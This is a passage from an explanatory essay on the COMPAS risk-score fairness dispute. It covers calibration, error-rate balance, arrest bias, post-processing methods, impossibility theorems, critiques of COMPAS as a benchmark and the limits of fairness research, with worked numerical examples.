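The main reply to Hedden is that defendants are unlike coins. *People are not coins* (Hertweck 2023), which summarises a paper Hertweck wrote with Viganò, Heitz and Loi, distinguishes predictions based on data about one person from predictions based on data about similar people. The mark on a coin describes that coin alone, whereas a COMPAS score depends on how other people with similar answers behaved. The four argue that the two kinds of prediction differ morally, so a criterion that is unnecessary for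 coins may still be necessary for defendants.

This weakens Hedden's argument but doesn't establish that defendants are owed equal error rates. Room B in the coin case has more errors because its coins are less predictable, and nobody can change that. But how predictable defendants are depends partly on what the designers chose to ask them, so a high error rate for one group might be a sign that the designers asked that group the wrong questions.

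That does not seem to be the explanation in Broward. Corbett-Davies and Goel's model of violent rearrest had an AUC of 0.76 for Black defendants and 0.75 for white ones. They equalized the FPRs by making the predictions for Black defendants worse, merging low-risk and high-risk people until the AUC fell to 0.57, barely better than chance. Fewer Black defendants then crossed the threshold, but those who did were no longer the riskiest.

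### What calibration misses

The same trick works against white or Black defendants, and a calibration test will not detect it. Corbett-Davies and colleagues give an example in which a decision-maker wants to release every white defendant. The numbers below fill in their example with 1,000 people of each race, 20% of whom reoffend, and a detention threshold of 30%:

| Score | Black defendants | White defendants |
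|---|---|---|
| 10% | 400, of whom 40 reoffend | none |
| 20% | 400, of whom 80 reoffend | 1,000, of whom 200 reoffend |
| 40% | 200, of whom 80 reoffend | none |

Each score matches the reoffending rate of the people who have it, so the score is calibrated. Yet the court detains 200 Black defendants and no white ones. Risk might vary as much among the white defendants as among the Black defendants, but the decision-maker has ignored all the information that would show this. In this case ProPublica's test would have detected the problem, because the false positive rate is 15% for Black defendants and zero for white defendants.

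Lenders in the United States once did something similar, a practice known as redlining. A bank that judges applicants only by neighbourhood can turn away creditworthy Black applicants, even if Black and white applicants from the same neighbourhood default equally often. Corbett-Davies and colleagues report no evidence that anyone designed a risk score this way on purpose, but careless design can have the same effect.

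COMPAS leaves out useful information about sex. Corbett-Davies and Goel found that in Broward, fewer than 50% of women with a score of 7 reoffended, compared with more than 60% of men. A woman with a 7 was about as likely to reoffend as a man with a 5. A score can therefore be roughly calibrated by race and still overstate women's risk. For this reason, some jurisdictions, including Wisconsin, use separate tools for men and women.

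The philosopher Benjamin Eva argued in 2022 that the weaker version of calibration is not enough for fairness, and proposed a further necessary condition called base rate tracking. It requires the difference between two groups' average scores to equal the difference between their base rates. Full calibration guarantees this, but the weaker version does not. Suppose the scores of 0.2 and 0.8 in the earlier example were relabeled as 0.1 and 0.9. Each score would still go with the same reoffending rate in both groups, but the group averages would be 20 points apart while the base rates are 15 points apart.

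*Reevaluating COMPAS* measured base rate tracking in four ways and found significant deviations every time. But the size and even the direction of the deviation depend on how one converts the decile scores into probabilities. If a higher-risk label counts as 1 and a low-risk label as 0, the averages in ProPublica's table are 59% for Black defendants and 35% for white defendants, and the gap of 24 points is twice the gap in base rates. If each label instead counts as the reoffending rate among all the Black and white defendants who received it (62% for higher-risk and 32% for low-risk), the averages are 49.5% and 42.3%. The gap is then only 7 points, so COMPAS understates the difference between the groups. Base rate tracking would also fail to detect the discrimination in the last table, where both groups average 20%, though Eva claims only that it is necessary for fairness.

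### Arrests and offences

Both sides treated a new arrest as if it were a new offence. Chouldechova calls this a key limitation of her analysis. She cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so some people in the data with no new arrest probably reoffended. If police catch one group more often than another, every measure in the dispute may be wrong.

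Suppose police in Broward caught every Black defendant who reoffended but only three in four of the white defendants who did. Suppose also that they arrested nobody by mistake, and that COMPAS had labelled the missing white reoffenders in the same way as the others. ProPublica's figures would change as follows:

| | Black, as recorded | White, as recorded | White, with missing reoffenders added |
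|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 39% | 52% |
| FPR | 45% | 23% | 15% |
| FNR | 28% | 48% | 48% |
| PPV | 63% | 59% | 79% |

The base rates are now nearly equal, so Northpointe could no longer use them to explain the gap in error rates. That gap is also wider, because some white defendants counted as false positives had reoffended. Predictive parity fails too, since a white defendant labeled higher-risk is much more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with the same label. Similarly, a score calibrated to arrest rates in both groups would overstate the risk of Black defendants relative to white ones.

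Nobody knows how close this is to the truth. The evidence of unequal policing is strong for drug offences. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2025) cites figures showing that Black and white Americans are equally likely to use marijuana illegally, but police arrest Black people for possession at about twice the rate. For violent crime, Corbett-Davies and colleagues cite research by Skeem and Lowenkamp that found the racial mix of people arrested is in line with victims' reports and with what people admit to in surveys.

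In Broward, 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants were rearrested for a violent offence. This gap is proportionally larger than the gap for all offences, so selective enforcement of minor laws is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai are less willing to rely on arrests for any offence, arguing that reliable data exist only on whom police arrest, not on who commits crimes.

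### The *Indiana Law Journal* study

In an *Indiana Law Journal* article, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai set out to show that race causes higher COMPAS scores and that correcting for this need not make society worse off. They used 60,789 scores from ProPublica's data for the risks of recidivism, violence and failure to appear in court, and compared Black defendants with everyone else in three ways. The first reweights the data until both groups have the same mix of recorded characteristics. The second pairs similar people and drops those without a match. The third, a causal forest, uses many decision trees to sort people into similar groups and compares scores within them. They report that being Black raises a person's score by 12% to 19%.

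These methods isolate the effect of race only if they hold fixed everything else that affects the score and differs between the groups. The article says it controls for criminal history, but its table of variables, which includes sex, year of birth, marital status and custody status, has no count of prior arrests or convictions. Black defendants in Broward are more likely to have prior arrests, and COMPAS takes criminal history into account, so some of the estimated effect of race may come from criminal records. If unequal policing produced those records, though, controlling for them would hide part of the bias.

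The article also reports that AI makes the bias worse. Black defendants were 2.07 times as likely as others to have a high-risk label in the original data, and 2.66 times as likely in the predictions of a logistic regression that Cofone and Khern-am-nuai trained on that data. But this model learned to predict COMPAS scores, not arrests, so the result does not show that COMPAS amplifies bias in policing. A model that predicts the more likely label for each person will often exaggerate existing differences. If 60% of one type of defendant and 40% of another have a high-risk label, such a model will give that label to all of the first type and none of the second.

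To estimate the cost of fairness, they trained models with and without a fairness constraint and checked the predictions against rearrests, using data corrected for the error Barenstein found. The article defines a "positive" prediction inconsistently, but its counts make sense only if it means low risk. On that reading, the results for 1,244 defendants were:

| Model | Non-reoffenders labelled high risk | Reoffenders labelled low risk |
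|---|---|---|
| Before statistical parity | 90 | 231 |
| After statistical parity | 3 | 421 |
| Before equalized odds | 141 | 151 |
| After equalized odds | 39 | 261 |

The model with statistical parity treats the races equally by labelling about 98% of all defendants low risk, so it misses 421 of 441 reoffenders. The equalized odds model is more useful. It makes about as many mistakes as before (300 instead of 292), but far fewer are false alarms. One would expect much of this change from just raising the threshold for everyone, and the error rates still differ between the groups.

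Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that the additional missed reoffenders are not necessarily a harm, because the model is failing to predict arrests, and arrests exaggerate offending by Black people. If a constraint corrects for no more than this exaggeration, they say, it does not make the public less safe. But they have no separate measure of offending, so they cannot check whether a constraint meets that condition. Their argument also covers only part of the increase. Under equalized odds, the number of missed reoffenders who were not Black rose from 89 to 128, and police bias against Black people cannot explain that rise.

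## How did the dispute shape research on fair algorithms?

Computer scientists were already studying fairness when ProPublica published its article. According to Matsui Smola and Smola, researchers in the 1960s and 1970s had proposed several definitions of a fair educational or employment test and shown that they cannot all hold at once. COMPAS gave the subject a public case with real data. Researchers then classified the fairness criteria, built methods to satisfy them, and tried to find out how much is still possible under the 2016 theorems.

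### Individuals and groups

Much of the earlier work aimed at statistical parity, under which the same share of each group gets a given decision. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, describe several versions. One learns a new representation of the data that hides group membership but keeps as much other information as possible. Another, based on the 80% rule in US employment law, limits the ratio between the groups' selection rates.

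In 2012 Cynthia Dwork and colleagues objected that statistical parity lets a bank accept qualified applicants from one group and unqualified ones from another, as long as the percentages match. They proposed individual fairness instead, which requires that similar people have similar chances of each outcome. But someone has to define "similar" for each task. For bail, that means deciding whether a 20-year-old with one prior offence is more like a 20-year-old with three or a 40-year-old with one. Hardt and colleagues note that a suitable measure of similarity can be hard to find.

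Group criteria need only scores, groups and outcomes, which ProPublica had published. The textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* (2023), by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, sorts them into three families:

| Family | Requirement | Criteria from the COMPAS dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Scores have the same distribution in each group | Statistical parity |
| Separation | Among people with the same outcome, scores have the same distribution in each group | Error rate balance |
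| Sufficiency | Among people with the same score, the same share of each group has the outcome | Calibration; predictive parity asks this only of the higher-risk label |

When base rates differ, a score cannot satisfy any two of these unless it is perfect or useless. The 2016 theorems cover separation and sufficiency. For independence and separation, write TPR for the true positive rate, 1 − FNR. A group with base rate p has a selection rate of p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR. If both groups have the same TPR and FPR, subtracting gives

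gap in selection rates = (p₁ − p₂) × (TPR − FPR)

The gap disappears only if the base rates are equal or the label is no more common among reoffenders than among others. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026) reach the same result in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*. They warn that many legal and professional frameworks rely on statistical parity because it needs no record of outcomes, and they recommend checking the base rates first.

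### Adjusting a finished score

Hardt and colleagues showed how to equalize error rates without retraining the model. Their method works as follows:

1. For each group, plot the FPR and TPR at every possible threshold. This is the group's ROC curve.
2. Find the points each group can reach. A single threshold gives a point on the curve, and choosing at random between two thresholds gives a point on the straight line between them.
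3. Find the points both groups can reach, and pick the one with the lowest cost, given a price for each kind of error.
4. For each group, set the threshold or pair of thresholds that produces this point. With a pair, people above both always get the label, people below both never do, and a weighted coin flip decides for those in between.

ProPublica's table has only one threshold, but that is enough for a small version. If both kinds of error cost the same, the method changes 15% of Black defendants' higher-risk labels to low and 19% of white defendants' low-risk labels to higher risk, picking the people at random:

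| | Black, before | Black, after | White, before | White, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPR | 45% | 38% | 23% | 38% |
| FNR | 28% | 38% | 48% | 38% |
| PPV | 63% | 63% | 59% | 51% |

More than 300 defendants of each race get a new label at random. The share of wrong labels rises from 35% to 38%, and the positive predictive values (PPVs) move apart, as Chouldechova's identity implies. Using all ten points of the score could reduce the loss of accuracy.

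Because both groups must be able to reach the chosen point, the group that is harder to predict limits accuracy for everyone. Hardt and colleagues see this as an advantage, since it gives the decision-maker a reason to collect better data on that group. They also define a weaker criterion, equal opportunity, which equalizes only the TPR. In lending, this means that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan in each group. Equal opportunity needs one threshold per group and no coin flips.

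Hardt and colleagues also prove a limit on all tests that use only scores, groups and outcomes. In one imaginary case, a score combines a person's record with their group membership, which looks like profiling. In another, a score uses only wealth, which predicts repayment and differs between groups. They chose the numbers so that scores, groups and outcomes have the same joint distribution in both cases. Error rates, positive predictive values and calibration are therefore identical too, so no one can use them to tell which kind of score a court or bank is using.

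### Keeping calibration

Equalizing both error rates generally breaks calibration. In *On Fairness and Calibration*, Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) studied how much error-rate equality a calibrated score can keep. They defined the generalized FPR as the average score of non-reoffenders, and the generalized FNR as 1 minus the average score of reoffenders. As in Kleinberg and colleagues' proof, calibration and the base rate fix the ratio between these two rates. When base rates differ, two groups can therefore match on one of the rates, or on one weighted sum of them, but can match on two such measures only if prediction is perfect.

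To get a single match, Pleiss and colleagues take the group with the lower error and withhold information about some of its members. A randomly chosen share α of them get the group's base rate as their score. If e₁ is the higher error, e₂ the lower one, and b₂ the second group's error when everyone in it gets the base rate, then

α = (e₁ − e₂)/(b₂ − e₂)

This method preserves calibration, and no calibrated score does better if the original predictions can't be improved. Pleiss and colleagues still call it unsatisfactory because it makes predictions worse for randomly chosen members of one group.

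The method fails altogether on COMPAS because it needs e₁ to be no greater than b₂. In the earlier scoring of Broward defendants by race and label, the generalized FPR was 0.48 for Black defendants (e₁) and 0.36 for white defendants. Even withholding all information about white defendants, by giving each of them the base rate as a score, raises their rate only to 0.39 (b₂). Pleiss and colleagues concluded that the most meaningful change would be to improve prediction with more data or more relevant features.

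### Room within the theorems

Courts act on labels, and labels can have equal error rates even when average scores differ. Reich and Vijaykumar built on this distinction. As Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, summarise their work, they enforced calibration on the scores and equal error rates on the decisions, and worked out when a suitable score exists. Here is a small example in which everyone with a score above 40% gets the higher-risk label:

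| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Above the threshold | 400 people at 75%, of whom 300 reoffend | 300 people at 50%, of whom 150 reoffend |
| Below the threshold | 400 people at 25%, of whom 100 reoffend | 500 people at 10%, of whom 50 reoffend |
| Base rate | 50% | 25% |
| FPR and FNR | 25% each | 25% each |

The scores are calibrated, and the error rates match under a single threshold. Predictive parity fails, with positive predictive values of 75% and 50% for the two groups. A judge would know about this difference from the scores but not from the labels alone.

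Penn and Patty drop the assumption that base rates are fixed. In their model, people decide how to behave partly based on the consequences of being labelled. An institution first equalizes error rates, using random adjustments like those of Hardt and colleagues. It then changes the penalties or rewards until both groups behave alike, so the base rates match and the conflict disappears. However, the same label may have to carry a different penalty for each group, which a criminal court would have trouble defending. The approach also works only if people respond to the penalties.

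Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, instead measure how much unfairness a score must contain. They assume only that the score is calibrated for the population as a whole, and prove that

balance gaps + calibration gaps = mean squared error × difference in group share

The balance gaps are the differences between the groups' average scores among people with the same outcome, and the calibration gaps are the differences between the groups' reoffending rates among people with the same score. Each gap gets more weight where there are many people and both groups are well represented. The last term is one group's share of reoffenders minus its share of non-reoffenders. Elzayn and Goldin call the right-hand side the total unfairness budget.

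If the Broward labels again count as scores of 62% and 32% for defendants of every race, the mean squared error is 0.226. Black defendants make up 66% of reoffenders and 55% of non-reoffenders, so the budget is about 0.026. The gap in average scores among non-reoffenders accounts for 32% of the budget, the gap among reoffenders for 24%, and calibration gaps for the other 44%. Scoring each label at the reoffending rate for the defendant's race would remove the calibration gaps, but the gaps in average scores would grow from about 6 points each to 12 among non-reoffenders and 10 among reoffenders.

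A more accurate score has a smaller total unfairness budget. Elzayn and Goldin use this to explain Bell and colleagues' finding that better models have more room to satisfy several fairness criteria approximately. An adjustment that leaves accuracy unchanged can only redistribute unfairness, while one that lowers accuracy adds to the total. In experiments on benchmark data, many fairness methods mostly redistributed it. Individual gaps can still be large when the total is small, because gaps in opposite directions cancel out.

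### No finite checklist

The "Pokémon theorem" of Matsui Smola and Smola concerns a different limit, which applies even when base rates are equal. Many fairness criteria compare the average of some quantity in two groups. According to the theorem, if the groups' data differ at all, then for any finite list of such comparisons that they pass, there is another that they fail. Suppose everyone in one group has two prior offences, while half of the other group has none and half has four. Both groups average two priors, but the share of people with more than three differs.

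The proof treats the difference between the groups as an arrow in a space with infinitely many dimensions. Each criterion checks one direction, and the groups pass if the arrow is at right angles to that direction. Even if the groups pass every check on the list, they fail a check along the arrow's own direction, because the arrow's length is not zero.

This shows that passing a checklist of criteria doesn't prove two groups are alike. Whether a remaining difference is unfair depends on what it is, since a gap in age or criminal record need not be. The difference can also be small in practice. On the COMPAS data, it became too small to measure after just two criteria, though Matsui Smola and Smola chose those two mathematically to capture as much of the variation in the data as possible.

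They also calculate how much useful information a decision can keep if it must be nearly fair. Let ε be the gap in selection rates and ρ the larger of the gaps in TPR and FPR. Then in each group

|TPR − FPR| ≤ (ε + ρ)/|p₁ − p₂|

The left-hand side measures how well the label separates reoffenders from others. For the original COMPAS labels, it is 27 points for Black defendants and 29 for white defendants, and ε + ρ is 45 points. The randomly adjusted labels lie exactly on the limit. They separate the outcomes by 23 points, with equal error rates and a selection gap of 2.8 points. But the limit does not include sufficiency, so it leaves out the 12-point gap in PPV that the adjustment creates.

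Methods that try to remove group information from the data did worse in the experiments, and most fell well short of the limit. Such data are often used for several tasks, and separation depends on each task's outcome. Language models have the same problem on a larger scale. An employer who screens applicants with a language model can compare its decisions with later job performance, but most chatbot answers involve no yes-or-no decision and no recorded outcome.

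### A test in eight domains

Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, tested a standard tool for adjusting finished models, Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer, which sets group thresholds as Hardt and colleagues proposed. The study covered eight domains, although two used the same law school data. The main measure was the largest difference between any two groups in the share of people who got a positive prediction. With statistical parity as the goal, the results for one type of model, gradient boosting, were:

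| Data | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 85.7 points | 57.1 points |
| Law school, first version | 35.1 | 3.0 |
| Law school, second version | 34.2 | 1.4 |
| Census income | 30.2 | 37.3 |
| Student performance | 23.7 | 21.5 |
| Healthcare | 9.2 | 1.3 |
| Consumer loans | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| Agricultural loans | 0.9 | 3.1 |

Across all the models, the tool narrowed the gap in 9 of the 14 cases where the gap started above 20 points, and widened it in 3 of the 4 cases where it started below 5.

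Tiny groups distorted some of these figures. The COMPAS test set had 1,235 people, but only seven were Asian and one was Native American, and these eight people determined every COMPAS result. When Narla left out groups with fewer than 30 people, the gap for the COMPAS model in the table fell from 36 points to 20, and 13 of the 14 large gaps narrowed. The other gap narrowed when Narla set the thresholds on data the model had not trained on.

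A smaller gap did not always mean better treatment. Before the adjustment, one model predicted default 2.8 times as often for the poorest quarter of borrowers as for the richest. Afterwards, it predicted default for about 40% of borrowers at every income level, twice the actual default rate. The adjustment tool also optimized a different measure of accuracy from the original model, so the fairness rule may not explain the whole increase in predicted defaults.

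### ProPublica's file as a benchmark

Narla's study and the Pokémon paper both used ProPublica's data, a decade after the original article. *It's COMPASlicated* (Bao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) explains how the data became a standard benchmark. They are free, describe real people, record their race and come from a famous case. Machine learning conferences sometimes give authors less than a week to answer reviewers, which favours data that anyone can download immediately. Once influential papers had used the data, later authors risked rejection if they left them out.

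Bao and colleagues object that such papers treat the file as a neutral record of who is dangerous. Apart from the follow-up error that Barenstein found, the two-year window counts arrests after a defendant's case closed, although a pretrial score should concern only the period before that. Courts also affect the outcomes, because someone in jail has little chance of being rearrested. Some authors know so little about the setting that they treat "high risk" as the desirable result because the file codes it as positive.

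Even perfect data would not show what happens in court, where judges can ignore a score. Some studies suggest that judges depart from recommendations more often for Black defendants. The meaning of "high risk" also varies, and one study found that predicted rearrest rates for this category ranged from 10% to 42% across tools. Bao and colleagues therefore advise against using COMPAS as a generic test of new algorithms and recommend well-designed simulations instead. For research on criminal justice itself, they encourage working with specialists who know how the data came about.

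### Has the research prevented harm?

In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2026) questions the research programme he helped to build. He argues that the fairness movement has been "only minimally effective" at preventing harm from automated decisions because it studies the statistics of algorithms instead of the institutions that use them.

Narayanan asks whether COMPAS would have been just if ProPublica had found no racial disparity. Courts would still have jailed people for crimes they might commit, using a score that defendants could hardly understand or challenge. He argues that comparisons between groups have drawn attention away from this problem, though he doesn't claim that it settles the matter. He cites a survey by Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson, who asked people to choose between being the victim of a crime and spending time in jail. They concluded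 that no existing tool can identify anyone dangerous enough to justify detention. If they are right, society would accept far fewer than the four detentions per prevented violent crime that Corbett-Davies and Goel assumed.

His other example is hiring software, which vendors advertise as having passed bias audits. He knows of no vendor that has let outsiders check whether its product predicts job performance. One video tool gave the same candidate a much higher score when testers added a bookshelf to the background. A tool can fail in this way and still pass fairness tests, since a purely random score satisfies both independence and separation.

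Narayanan grants that the movement has had some success. Amazon scrapped a gender-biased résumé screener, Facebook changed how it targets ads, and UK police altered a risk tool that flagged too many people from poorer areas. He says none of this would have happened without public scrutiny and legal pressure. He also cites a simulation by Kleinberg and other colleagues, in which replacing judges' bail decisions with predictions could cut jailing by up to 41.9% without raising crime, while reducing racial disparities. His case that the overall effect was small rests on examples, and he admits it is hard to test whether modest improvements delay deeper reform.

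*Fairness and Machine Learning* calls equal error rates a meaningful measure but says they should only be used to help diagnose discrimination in the whole system, never as a constraint. In Broward County, the gap between false positive rates of 45% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants gave researchers reason to examine age, policing and the penalties attached to a high score. A court required to equalize the rates could do so without examining any of these, by changing the risk labels of about 300 defendants of each race at random.
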